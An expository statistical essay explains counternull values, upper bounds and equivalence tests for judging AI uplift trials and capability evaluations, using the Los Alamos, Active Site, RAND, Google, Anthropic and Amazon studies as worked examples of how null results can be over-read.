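The p-value is a count of assignments divided by their total number, so a small change in the tested effect often leaves it unchanged. This is why Bind and Rubin write that the counternull value "is rarely unique". The counternull set contains all the non-null effects that have the same p-value as the null value. Bind and Rubin want researchers to be required to report this set, to guard against reading a null result as no effect. They also argue that constructing the set makes researchers think about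 what a non-null effect would be.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory that is small enough to show both the method and its limits. The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience for a common three-day procedure. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, which is one of 252 possible ways to divide the ten into two equal arms.

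Three of the five people in the model arm completed all three days on the first attempt, and one of the five in the control arm did. Doubling the observed effect, on the log scale for ratios, implies a model-arm success rate of 100% with the risk difference, 90% with the odds ratio, and an impossible 180% with the risk ratio.

Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.52. With four successes in all, it could otherwise have given only 0.048 or 1. The counternull odds ratio is about 30 if the researcher doubles the smaller tail. It is about 11 under the other definition of a two-sided p-value, where the p-value drops abruptly from 1 to 0.55 at an odds ratio of 10. Exact tests reject the null hypothesis too rarely in small samples, so some statisticians would count only half the probability of the observed result, a correction known as the mid-p-value. That would lower the p-value to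 0.29 but change the counternull only from 30 to 29.

The number of days completed gives more information than success or failure. On their first attempts, the people in the model arm completed 1, 3, 1, 3 and 3 days, and those in the control arm completed 1, 1, 1, 3 and 0. The model arm averaged 2.2 days and the control arm 1.2, a difference of one day. If the model made no difference to anyone, 46 of the 252 possible ways to assign these people to the two arms would give the model arm an average at least one day higher, so the one-sided p-value is 0.18.

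To find the counternull set, the researcher looks for a gain that would make a difference of one day or less equally rare, occurring in 46 assignments. No gain gives exactly that count. The count is 58 for any gain between about 1.5 and 1.67 days, and it drops to 37 just above 1.67. The best available answer is a counternull of about 1.7 days, with no exact match. Doubling the observed difference gives two days, for which the count is 35.

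A gain of 1.7 days for everyone is also impossible, since one person completed all three days without the model and could not have gained any. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the assumption of an equal effect on everybody too strong in general, though it makes the search practical by leaving only one number to vary. The assumption is unworkable when the outcome is simply success or failure. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (Ding and Dasgupta, 2015) points out that an equal effect can then take only three values: the model turns everyone's failure into success, turns everyone's success into failure, or changes nothing.

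A more realistic hypothesis for such outcomes specifies how many people the model would help. Suppose it never hinders anyone, and six of the ten novices would complete the procedure with it but not without it. A difference no larger than the one observed would then occur in 80 or 81 of the 252 assignments, depending on which six they are. If the model would help seven people, the count is 35. To find the counternull, we match this count to 66, the number of assignments that would favour the model at least as much as the observed result if it helped nobody. The counternull therefore lies between six and seven people out of ten. Doubling the risk difference would have given eight, but the model could have helped seven at most, because one person succeeded without it and two failed with it. Rigdon and Hudgens (2015), in *Randomization inference for treatment effects on a binary outcome*, developed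 exact confidence sets for the average effect on outcomes of this type.

Romero-Severson and colleagues would probably object to the whole exercise. They describe their results as consistent with uplift, but they argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail how participants use a model and where they go wrong. Differences between people do not invalidate a randomization test, because it does not assume that participants are alike. They do make its result imprecise, and the Los Alamos figures support that concern. "Six or seven out of ten" has no more support than "nobody", even though it sounds like strong evidence of danger.

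The assumption of equal effects also matters less for scores than it seems to. *Beyond the Sharp Null* (2017) proves that, in a one-sided test, a hypothesis that the model helps nobody and harms some people never has a higher p-value than the hypothesis of no effect. The same reasoning works in the other direction. If the hypothesis that everyone gains exactly two points has a p-value of 0.10, then any hypothesis that everyone gains at least two points, even by unequal amounts, has a p-value of at most 0.10.

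### The reference assignments and the Counternull package

A randomization test must use the assignments that the trial could have produced. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* gives an example with eight participants, in which three of four succeed in one arm and none of four in the other. The p-value ranges from 0.047 to 0.125 depending on how the participants were assigned. Active Site randomized its morning and afternoon participants separately, so a counternull set for that trial should be calculated by re-randomizing within each of those two groups.

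A free R package called Counternull does the counting. Mabene's *Randomization-Based Inference Using Counternull* demonstrates it on an experiment that exposed half of 156 fish to flashing lights. The exposed fish turned by 3.09 degrees more on average. In 56 of 1,000 random assignments, the difference was at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.056. The package reports a counternull set from 5.78 to 5.82 degrees, which is lower than the 6.18 degrees given by doubling the observed difference.

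This gap comes from how the package counts extreme results, not from skewed data. The package counts results in both tails when it tests zero, but only those on the side nearer zero when it tests a possible counternull, and the target count stays at 56. A like-for-like comparison would use a target of about 28 and give a value slightly above 6. The package also reports a "negative" set of around −5.85 degrees, because it ignores the sign of the difference. Researchers should disregard that set, since −5.85 is almost nine degrees from the estimate, while zero is only three degrees away.

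Users can correct the mismatch themselves. The package's manual, *Randomization-Based Inference* (Mabene and Bind, 2024), describes a "counts" setting that controls the range of counts accepted as a match, so users can ask for half the two-sided number. By default the package tries 10,000 effect sizes and returns nothing if none matches. In a trial with hundreds of participants, trying more values may produce a match. In a trial with ten, there may be no match to find, and the researcher can then accept a wider range of counts and label the result as approximate.

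## What happens when the estimated uplift is zero or negative

The counternull always lies on the same side of the null value as the estimate, so it is a larger gain if people with the model did slightly better and a larger loss if they did slightly worse. In the second case, reporting the counternull would suggest that the model hinders people, even though the purpose of reporting it is to warn readers about uplift.

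### A counternull that points to harm

The estimated uplift was negative for the primary outcome of the Active Site trial, in which four of 77 novices succeeded with a model and five of 76 without one. Hong and colleagues had registered the difference between the two success rates as the quantity they would estimate, so the natural counternull is twice that difference, or −2.8 percentage points. On the ratio scale, the counternull is the square of the risk ratio of 0.79, or 0.62. Either counternull implies a success rate of about 4% with a model, compared with 6.6% without.

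The trial therefore supports the hypothesis that the model cuts novices' success by more than a third as strongly as it supports the hypothesis that the model has no effect. That statement is correct, and it prevents one of the errors that worried Rosenthal and Rubin, which is to think the trial showed an effect of exactly zero. But in a safety assessment the serious mistake is to overlook a gain, and a ratio of 0.62 or 1 is not a gain. The trial's 95% interval extends to a ratio of 2.62, and a reader who sees only the null value and the counternull would not know that.

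Two more successes would have put the model arm ahead and changed the counternull from 0.62 to 1.40. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people finished because they had to succeed at three tasks, and multiplying three probabilities gives a small one.

A negative counternull may reflect a real effect, since models can mislead people. In the trial's molecular cloning task, models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says outside testers found "minimal and sometimes negative utility" for people with less technical training. It is reasonable to ask whether a model hinders novices, but a developer deciding how tightly to guard the model needs to know how much it might help novices.

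The same report shows how a company can use such a result in a real decision. Google lists preliminary results from the trial, which it credits to Panoplia Laboratories, among its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give dangerous uplift to people with low to medium resources. Reporting a counternull of 0.62 would only have made that evidence look more reassuring.

### Converting a one-sided p-value

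A one-sided test suits a safety question, but it has no counternull. Its p-value always rises as the hypothesized benefit increases, so no other effect size has the same p-value as zero effect. In the Active Site trial, the p-value is 0.37 for the hypothesis that the models halve the odds of success, 0.76 for the hypothesis that they have no effect, and 0.96 for the hypothesis that they double the odds.

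The researcher therefore has to convert to a two-sided p-value first. Doubling the published figure works only when the estimate favours the model. Here it would give 1.52, which is too large to be a probability, so the researcher has to double the other tail, the probability of four or fewer successes in the model arm.

With a test based on a bell curve, the other tail is one minus the published one-sided p-value. Hong and colleagues originally registered such a test, the two-proportion z-test. On the final data it would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.64, so the other tail would be 0.36 and the two-sided p-value 0.72.

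They switched to Fisher's exact test before they knew which arm was which, because there were too few successes for the bell curve to be a good approximation. With Fisher's test, the observed result belongs to both tails, so subtraction is not enough. One minus 0.759 is 0.241, the probability of three or fewer successes in the model arm. The researcher has to add the probability of exactly four, which is 0.251. That makes 0.492, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.98. (R's built-in test, which uses the other definition of a two-sided p-value, gives 0.75.)

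Searching for the other odds ratio with a p-value of 0.98 gives 0.61, and so does the shortcut of squaring the observed odds ratio of 0.78. Both methods therefore put the counternull in the direction of AI being unhelpful. You can't calculate the 0.98 from the published 0.759 alone, because the conversion requires the number of successes in each arm. Researchers who registered a one-sided test can keep it as their main result, but they should report the two-sided p-value beside the counternull.

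### Two models with opposite signs

RAND's red-team study tested two models, and Mouton and colleagues give the results for each. Every group had four teams. The study is usually quoted as a single comparison, in which teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one.

| Comparison with internet only | Difference in score | Two-sided p-value | Counternull |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM A | +0.12 | 0.87 | +0.24 |
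| LLM B | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.12 |
| Both models | −0.22 | 0.64 | −0.44 |

The counternull for both models together is the average of their separate counternulls, and it describes neither model. A reader who sees only −0.44 would not learn that one of the models had a positive estimate.

LLM A's counternull at least points towards uplift, but it is too small to cause concern. An effect of that size would raise the average plan score from 3.52 to 3.76 on a nine-point scale. The individual scores give a 95% interval from about 1.6 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the study could not exclude a gain more than seven times the counternull. The counternull is small because the estimate happened to be near zero, which is possible even in a very imprecise study.

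The sign of the estimate also depended on what the experts scored. Teams with LLM A averaged 0.50 points lower than the internet-only teams on biological feasibility. They did better on operational feasibility in three of the four scenarios and equally well in the fourth. The counternull would be −1.00 for the biology scores and positive for the operations scores.

Mouton and colleagues suggest several reasons for LLM B's lower scores, such as unchecked false information and time lost on checking, but say their data cannot settle the matter. With a p-value of 0.25, the lower scores may be due to chance. Printing −1.12 beside the p-value could lead readers to look for reasons why the model did harm, just as readers of the Active Site trial looked for reasons why the models failed to help.

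### When nobody succeeds

If nobody succeeds in either arm, the estimated risk difference is zero. The counternull would be twice that estimate, which is also zero, the null value itself, so strictly speaking there is no counternull. This is true whether each arm has 10 people or 10,000, although the larger trial is much better evidence that success is rare.

When neither arm has any successes, ratios don't give a useful counternull. The risk ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Fisher's test has only one possible result, so every odds ratio, even one million, has a p-value of 1 and would count as a counternull.

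A ratio also fails if only the control arm scores zero. If three of 50 people succeed with the model and none of 50 without it, the risk ratio is infinite. A search with Fisher's test finds no counternull either. It would need an odds ratio at which the probability of three or fewer successes in the model arm is 0.12, but with only three successes in total, that probability is always 1. The risk difference still works, and doubling it gives a counternull of 12 percentage points.

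Statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to each arm so that the odds ratio can be calculated, but this adjustment can then determine the answer. If 20 people with the model and 100 without it all fail, the adjusted odds ratio is 4.9 in the model's favour and the counternull is 24, entirely because the arms differ in size.

A run of failures does put an upper bound on the success rate. Let π be the true probability of success in each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is

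(1 − π)ⁿ

The data reject any π that would make this probability less than 0.05. The largest π that survives is the one for which

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05

and solving for π gives the exact 95% upper bound:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

There is also a version that needs no calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small π the logarithm of 1 − π is close to −π. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives *n*π ≈ 3, or

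π ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is always slightly too high, so it errs on the cautious side.

| Attempts, all failed | Twice the estimated difference | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

These bounds are one-sided, so software that prints a two-sided 95% interval for the same data will usually give a higher figure, such as 17% for 20 attempts.

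The bound on the model arm's success rate also limits the uplift in percentage points. Uplift is the model arm's rate minus the control arm's, so it cannot be larger than the model arm's rate. If 20 people with the model all fail, we can reject any uplift above 14 points, whatever happened in the control arm. The bound does not limit the ratio of the two rates. A model could raise the chance of success a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and a trial of this size would almost certainly record no successes in either arm.

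### Google's 13 unsolved challenges

Developers also report scores of zero from capability tests, in which the model works alone and there is no control arm. In November 2025, Google published results from testing Gemini 3 Pro against a "critical capability level" (CCL), a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may raise the risk of severe harm. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an established cybersecurity set, enough to trigger an internal alert. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a new, more realistic set from beginning to end. Google wrote that these preliminary results "confirm that Gemini 3 Pro is still below the CCL".

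How much a result of zero rules out depends on the number of attempts. Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and treated a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. The true success rate per attempt could be as high as 26% for a challenge with 10 failed attempts, but only as high as 1.5% for one with 200.

Generalising to other attacks requires counting challenges instead of attempts. The model failed all 13 challenges, which gives an upper bound of 21% on its success rate, so it might be able to solve one in five challenges of this type. This bound is only a rough guide because it treats the 13 as a random sample, whereas Google designed the set to cover particular patterns of attack.

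Pooling the attempts, of which there were at least 130, would give a much more reassuring bound of 2.3% or lower. If every challenge had the same number of attempts, this would be a valid limit on the average success rate across those 13 challenges. It would reveal little about a fourteenth challenge, because repeating one challenge does not show how the model would do on another.

Google relied on more than the zero. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before the company made its decision, and the threshold is defined by expected harm rather than the share of challenges solved. Still, "confirm" is a strong word for a result that is consistent with success on one challenge in five.

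### Using partial progress instead

Evaluators could avoid many of these problems by measuring how far people get. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues also did this, dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model arm than of the control arm completed each step except the final step of molecular cloning. The counternull would therefore point towards uplift for 21 steps, although it points away from uplift for the primary outcome.

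There are good reasons to use partial outcomes. Under the primary outcome, someone who failed at the last step counts the same as someone who never started, although the first person might well have finished with more time. Partial outcomes also produce more successes, which makes the estimates more precise and the doubling shortcut more reliable.

But "21 of 22" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The steps depend on each other, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. The total also depends on how the work is divided into steps, and Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its own summary of the same trial. Seven of the 22 steps record only that participants had started a task or requested materials, correct or not. People with a model made their first request for cloning materials sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone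 else.

Hong and colleagues also analyzed the furthest step each person reached and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task. This is moderate evidence of a benefit, and a fairer summary than the count of steps.

A lead at an intermediate milestone can also disappear before the task is completed. In the cloning task, 22 people in the model arm reached an intermediate milestone and 12 of them succeeded, while 18 in the control arm reached it and 14 succeeded. This does not show that the models hurt performance after the milestone, because the numbers are small and the comparison among people who reached it is no longer randomized.

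### Choosing the outcome after seeing the data

Hong and colleagues preregistered one milestone for each task. The table gives the counternull for each final outcome and each milestone, in percentage points.

| Task | Final success, model vs control | Counternull | Milestone, model vs control | Counternull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% vs 55.3% | +27.1 | 75.3% vs 64.5% | +21.7 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% vs 18.4% | −5.7 | 28.6% vs 23.7% | +9.8 |
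| Virus production | 18.2% vs 11.8% | +12.7 | 13.0% vs 13.2% | −0.3 |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% vs 6.6% | +7.6 | 18.2% vs 9.2% | +17.9 |

In two of the four tasks, the counternull changes sign between the milestone and the final outcome. A developer looking for reassurance could quote −5.7 points and a critic could quote +17.9, both correctly calculated from the same trial.

The count of steps also depends on the cut-off used. The registered milestone for virus production required a measured efficiency above 25%. Ten people in each arm reached it, so the model arm, which had one more member, was very slightly behind. The list of 22 steps used a 5% cut-off for the same measurement, and the model arm was ahead. With the registered cut-off, the count would have been 20 of 22. There is no sign that anyone chose the lower figure to favour the models, but a reader cannot tell from the count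 how much it depends on such choices.

The counternull doubles the bias from selective reporting. Suppose a model has no effect, and an evaluator measures four unrelated outcomes and reports only the one with the best result. On average, that estimate will be about one standard error above zero, and its counternull will be about two standard errors above zero.

Changing an outcome late can be legitimate. After the trial, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original, to allow for the small amounts of material they had supplied. The lower threshold is why more people in the model arm passed the final test (14) than reached the milestone (10). The researchers made the change before they knew who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the threshold to suit a conclusion.

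Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis that they label as post hoc. Because so few people had finished, they combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which assumes that the effects on different tasks are related and uses the results from each task to refine the estimates for the others. For the core sequence, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 78% probability that the true ratio is above 1. Squaring 1.32 gives about 1.7, whereas the raw data gave a counternull of 0.62. The 1.7 is only a rough analogue, since the Bayesian model produces no p-value. Data from the other tasks changed the direction of the estimate, and that change is only as credible as the assumption that AI models help with all the tasks to a similar degree.

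An evaluator who expects few successes should therefore fix the partial outcome and its cut-offs before the trial. The furthest step each person reaches is a good candidate, because it counts every participant once and can be analysed with a rank test. The report should still include the final outcome and, if nobody achieves it, print the upper bound beside the zero.

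## Comparing the counternull with the uplift that would matter

A counternull of 1.76 points on OpenAI's ten-point scale is worrying only if a gain of that size would make an attack noticeably more likely. To judge this, readers need to know the smallest uplift of concern, which is the smallest effect that would change a safety decision, such as whether to release a model or how tightly to guard it. Researchers have to set this threshold before they see the data, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a figure just above whatever the trial found.

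### Fixing the threshold in advance

Safety policies sometimes name a threshold without giving its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy that set its threshold at "material uplift", to be measured in uplift trials, but did not define how much uplift is material.

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem when deciding how large a benefit a trial should be able to detect. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, distinguish an important difference from a realistic one. They recommend asking the people affected, or a panel of experts, what would be important, and using conventional labels such as a "medium" effect only as a last resort. A safety threshold should be based on importance, however unlikely the effect may seem. Cook and colleagues also point out that halving the difference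 to be detected quadruples the number of participants needed. This gives an evaluator with a small budget a reason to choose a large threshold.

One way to derive a threshold is to start from harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. If the model changes only *P*, the extra harm is *N* × *h* times the rise in *P*. Dividing the extra harm that society would tolerate by *N* × *h* therefore gives the smallest uplift of concern.

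Suppose there are 200 attempts a year at some cybercrime, each success costs $10 million, and regulators would tolerate $20 million of extra harm a year. The threshold is then 20 ÷ (200 × 10), or one percentage point. If the model also attracts more attackers, the threshold has to be lower.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that this calculation cannot yet give a defensible number for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that nobody has data on any of the three quantities. A biological threshold therefore rests largely on expert judgement.

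In 2025, Anthropic published such a threshold in the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its threat analysis indicated that multiplying performance by five or more would create significant additional risk, while a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Anthropic applied similar limits to a trial in which people wrote plans, although it considered written plans a much weaker guide to real attacks.

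### Percentage points or multiples

The cybercrime threshold is absolute (a gain in percentage points) and Anthropic's is relative (a multiple), so the two are equivalent at only one control-arm success rate.

| Success rate without the model | A gain of 5 points, as a multiple | A doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 50 |
| 5% | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 11 | 0.5 |

When success is rare, an absolute threshold can miss a large relative increase. A model could make novices ten times as likely to succeed, from 0.5% to 5%, and the gain would still be below a threshold of five percentage points. A relative threshold has the opposite problem, because a gain of half a point can exceed it.

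The same data can pass a test based on the risk difference and fail one based on the risk ratio. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, show this with a hypothetical medical trial meant to establish that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one. The old treatment is expected to fail in 5% of patients, and doctors would accept anything under 10%. With 400 patients per arm, 24 fail on the new treatment and 20 on the old. The 95% interval for the risk difference ends at 4.2 points, below the limit of five points, but the interval for the risk ratio ends at 2.14, so the trial has not ruled out a doubling. The results differ because the true rates could be 3% on the old treatment and 7% on the new, which are only four points apart but differ by a factor of more than two.

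The Active Site trial has the same ambiguity. Hong and colleagues designed it to detect a rise of 21.6 points, or a factor of 2.15. If that had been the smallest uplift of concern, their result would have excluded it when measured in points but not when measured as a ratio.

White and colleagues recommend naming the measure in the protocol, and suggest choosing it by asking whether the limit would be 8% or 6% if the control rate turned out to be 3% instead of 5%. They also propose deciding in advance how the limit should change if the control rate differs from what was expected. Researchers may adjust a limit in response to the control rate, provided they control the extra risk of error, but never in response to the estimated effect. This approach would suit uplift trials, whose organisers often have little idea how many novices will succeed unaided.

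An absolute threshold is better for judging expected harm, because the extra harm depends on the rise in *P* and not on the ratio. But the threshold has to account for the number of attempts. If a million people try something, a rise of 0.1 percentage points means a thousand more successes.

### The half-threshold rule

Once a threshold is set, readers can check a null result in their heads. If the estimated gain is more than half the threshold, its counternull is above the threshold, and "no material uplift" does not follow from the null result.

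For a difference between two averages, let *d* be the estimate and Δ the threshold. The counternull is 2*d*, so if *d* is greater than Δ/2, the threshold lies between zero and the counternull. The data then support an uplift of exactly Δ better than they support no uplift. If the result is also non-significant at the two-sided 5% level, the 95% confidence interval includes Δ.

On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between no effect and a threshold ratio is the square root of the threshold, so the halfway point for Anthropic's limit of 2.8 is 1.67. In Anthropic's trial, people with basic internet access scored 25% on average and people who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 1.70. The counternull is 1.70 squared, or 2.89, just above the level that Anthropic considered acceptable.

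On the original scale, however, the gain of 17 percentage points doubles to 34, which implies a score of 59% and a ratio of about 2.4. That is below the limit. The verdict therefore depends on a choice of scale that Anthropic had no reason to make in advance, since it did not report a counternull. (The fivefold limit has a different problem: if 100% is the top score, nobody can score five times an average of 25%.)

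It is also unclear whether the Sonnet 4 result was significant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists it as non-significant. Anthropic gives the scores as 25% ± 13% and 42% ± 11% without explaining the ± figures. If they are standard errors, the difference is one standard error from zero. If they are standard deviations, the difference is about three standard errors from zero, with groups of eight to ten people. Anthropic did not base its decision on this trial alone. It was also cautious about Opus 4, whose uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8 but too close for the company to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

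A counternull below the threshold does not establish safety, since even a very imprecise trial can produce a small counternull. In RAND's red-team study, one model had a counternull of only 0.24 points, although the 95% interval extended to 1.8. Researchers who want to support the claim that uplift is below the threshold need a method designed for that purpose, such as the equivalence tests described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017).

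### Amazon's definition of material uplift

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have defined "material uplift" numerically. Their paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), reports one of the largest uplift trials so far. They recruited 527 participants with limited scientific training (the published group sizes add up to 531) and had them write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which nobody carried out.

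Each domain had three groups. The first planned with the model from the start, the second planned without it and then stopped, and the third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the same plans on the second day. Gupta and colleagues compared the first group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two to test planning from scratch, which in biology meant 49 plans against 90. They compared the third group's plans before and after revision to test the model's use in revising.

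Experts rated each stage without knowing which plans had involved the model. They scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated each plan's chance of success. To count as material uplift, the gain on at least one rating had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the rating's range. The same rating had to meet both conditions in planning and again in revision.

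Only the radiological domain met this definition, although it had the smallest groups. Gupta and colleagues write that the biological and nuclear domains "showed no material uplift". In the chemical domain, the model raised the operational ratings of revised plans, but not by enough to meet the definition.

Under a rule like this, a domain receives the default verdict of "no material uplift" if every rating fails at least one condition. Each added condition therefore makes that verdict easier to reach, whether or not the model helps.

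The correction for multiple comparisons is needed because a trial with many outcomes will probably show a "significant" gain somewhere by luck. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the chance as about 22% for ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of falsely favouring the drug. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. The method is stricter than necessary when outcomes are highly correlated, as *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* illustrates. Ratings of the same plan by the same experts probably are highly correlated.

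The minimum gain applies to the estimate, not the true effect. If the model's true gain is exactly 10% of the range, the estimate will fall below the minimum about half the time, however many people take part.

For the ratings expressed as probabilities, 10% of the range is ten percentage points, which is very hard to reach when success is rare. In biology, the technical experts gave plans written with the model an average 2.6% chance of reaching their casualty goal. The model can have raised that chance by at most 2.6 points, so the gain could not count as material even if the chance without the model had been 0.1%. Yet elsewhere in the framework, Gupta and colleagues treat an average chance of 4% on this rating as enough to cross a separate threshold for reliability.

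Requiring success in two comparisons further reduces power. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the simplest case: if a medical trial has 80% power for each of two independent outcomes, it has 64% power to find both significant. In Amazon's study, the two comparisons also measure different abilities. A model might be very useful to someone starting from nothing but add little to a finished plan. Gupta and colleagues emphasise this difference, and found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain.

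### A worked example

The published group sizes are enough for a rough calculation of what the biology trial could have missed, given some assumptions. Suppose that a rating runs from 0 to 10, individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the model's true gain is 1 point, exactly the 10% threshold. The standard error for 49 plans against 90 is

2 × √(1/49 + 1/90) = 0.355 points

Gupta and colleagues do not state how many comparisons they corrected for, so 20 is also an assumption. For revision, suppose the true gain is again 1 point and first-day and second-day scores correlate at 0.5. The table uses a bell-curve approximation, whereas Amazon used rank tests.

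| Conditions for one rating | Chance of meeting them |
|---|---|
| Significant in planning, uncorrected | 80% |
| Significant in planning, corrected for 20 comparisons | 42% |
| As above, with an estimate of at least 1 point | 42% |
| As above, and the same conditions met in revision | 24% |

The minimum gain does not reduce the chance in the third row because an estimate already has to reach 1.07 points to be significant after the correction. Without the correction, an estimate of 0.70 would be significant, and the minimum gain would reduce the chance from 80% to 50%.

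So a model whose true gain on a rating is exactly at the threshold would fail to qualify on that rating about three times out of four. It would be more likely to qualify in the whole domain if it improved several ratings, since qualifying on one is enough. The chance of qualifying on a single rating rises to about 85% with a true gain of 1.5 points in both comparisons, and to over 99% with a gain of 2 points. GraphPad, a statistical software company, advises that a negative result is strong evidence only if the study had high power to detect the smallest effect that matters. By that standard, a negative verdict here would be good evidence against a gain of 2 points but poor evidence against a gain of 1.

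Now suppose the planning comparison gives an estimate of 0.6 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.09. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by 20, capping it at 1. The estimate is also below the 1-point minimum, so the rating fails both conditions. But because the estimate is more than half the minimum, the counternull of 1.2 points exceeds it. The p-value for a true gain of exactly 1 point is 0.26, well above the 0.09 for no gain.

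The correction changes neither the estimate nor the counternull. But it makes the p-value useless to report with the counternull, because a corrected p-value of 1 applies to zero, 1.2 and every value between them. Researchers should report the uncorrected p-value beside the counternull and give the corrected one separately.

If the estimate were 0.4 points, the counternull would be 0.8, below the threshold. The 95% interval would still extend to 1.1, so this result would not rule out a material gain either.

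### Strict rules and false alarms

Amazon has good reason to be strict. If a developer tested a model with no effect on 20 independent ratings at the usual significance level, the chance of at least one significant result in the model's favour would be about 40%. A developer that retrained its model after every such result would waste much effort, and people would soon stop taking its warnings seriously. Under the worked example's assumptions, a model with no effect would meet all of Amazon's conditions on a given rating in fewer than one in 100,000 trials.

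The second comparison also protects against a weakness in the design. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from four more hours of work. Gupta and colleagues also require a gain in planning, so they avoid treating the effect of extra time as uplift. Because they fixed their criteria beforehand, nobody could move the threshold after seeing which domains were close to it.

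But a rule can be stricter than its purpose requires. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, point out that if a drug must succeed on two independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, it has only a 0.06% chance of wrongly passing. They suggest relaxing the significance level for each outcome to recover some power. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* calls the properties of such trials "punitive" and makes a similar suggestion.

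The burden of proof also falls on a different party in a safety trial. In drug regulation, strict rules stop a company from claiming a benefit too easily. In an uplift trial, the developer usually hopes to find no effect, and the same rules make that outcome more likely. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for lenient corrections for this reason, warning that Bonferroni "can hide real risks", and want researchers to report raw and corrected p-values together. (They would plan trials around a much larger threshold than Amazon's, such as a fivefold gain.)

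The strictness matters most when a company uses the rule to clear a model. After the radiological result, the developers added training data aimed at the problem and updated the content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that follow-up testing "confirmed" that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The changes may well have been effective, but in the worked example, a rating with a true gain of 1 point would fail to qualify in about three retests out of four even if the developers had changed nothing. The estimates and counternulls from the retest would show how far the uplift had fallen.

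### Reading many counternulls at once

Reporting counternulls is harder for a study like Amazon's than for a trial with one outcome. If the experts rated every stage on every measure, there were 29 ratings in biology and about 100 across the four domains. With two comparisons per rating, that makes roughly 200 counternulls.

Some counternulls would exceed the threshold by chance. In the worked example, a model with no effect has an 8% chance of an estimate above 0.5 points on any one rating, which would put the counternull above 1. Across 20 independent ratings, the chance of at least one such counternull is about 81%. Correlation between the ratings would lower that figure, but a critic who quoted only the largest counternull would still make the mistake that the Bonferroni correction was meant to prevent.

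It is better to decide beforehand which counternull to interpret, since the correction leaves the counternulls unchanged. Researchers could choose a single rating, such as the overall chance of success, or average the ratings into one score and fix a threshold for that score. With an average, small gains on many ratings, none of them significant alone, can also add up to a clear result. The remaining counternulls can go in an appendix, provided the researchers include all of them.

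## Choosing between the counternull, a confidence limit and an equivalence test

Several methods can show that the uplift is below a chosen threshold, which the counternull cannot do, and most are no harder to calculate. The table compares them with the counternull for the primary outcome of the Active Site trial, in which four of 77 novices with a model and five of 76 without one completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues published the two confidence intervals, the power figures and the Bayesian estimate. The other results can be calculated from these counts.

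| Method | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Counternull | Risk ratio 0.62 | A cut of more than a third fits the data as well as no effect |
| 95% confidence interval, risk ratio | 0.24 to 2.62 | The data do not reject any ratio in this range |
| 95% confidence interval, risk difference | −9.9 to +6.9 points | The same, in percentage points |
| One-sided 95% upper limit | Risk ratio 2.2, or +5.4 points | The data reject anything larger |
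| Equivalence test, fivefold increase | p = 0.0006 | Ruled out |
| Equivalence test, gain of 15 points | p = 0.0004 | Ruled out |
| Equivalence test, doubling | p = 0.07 | Not ruled out |
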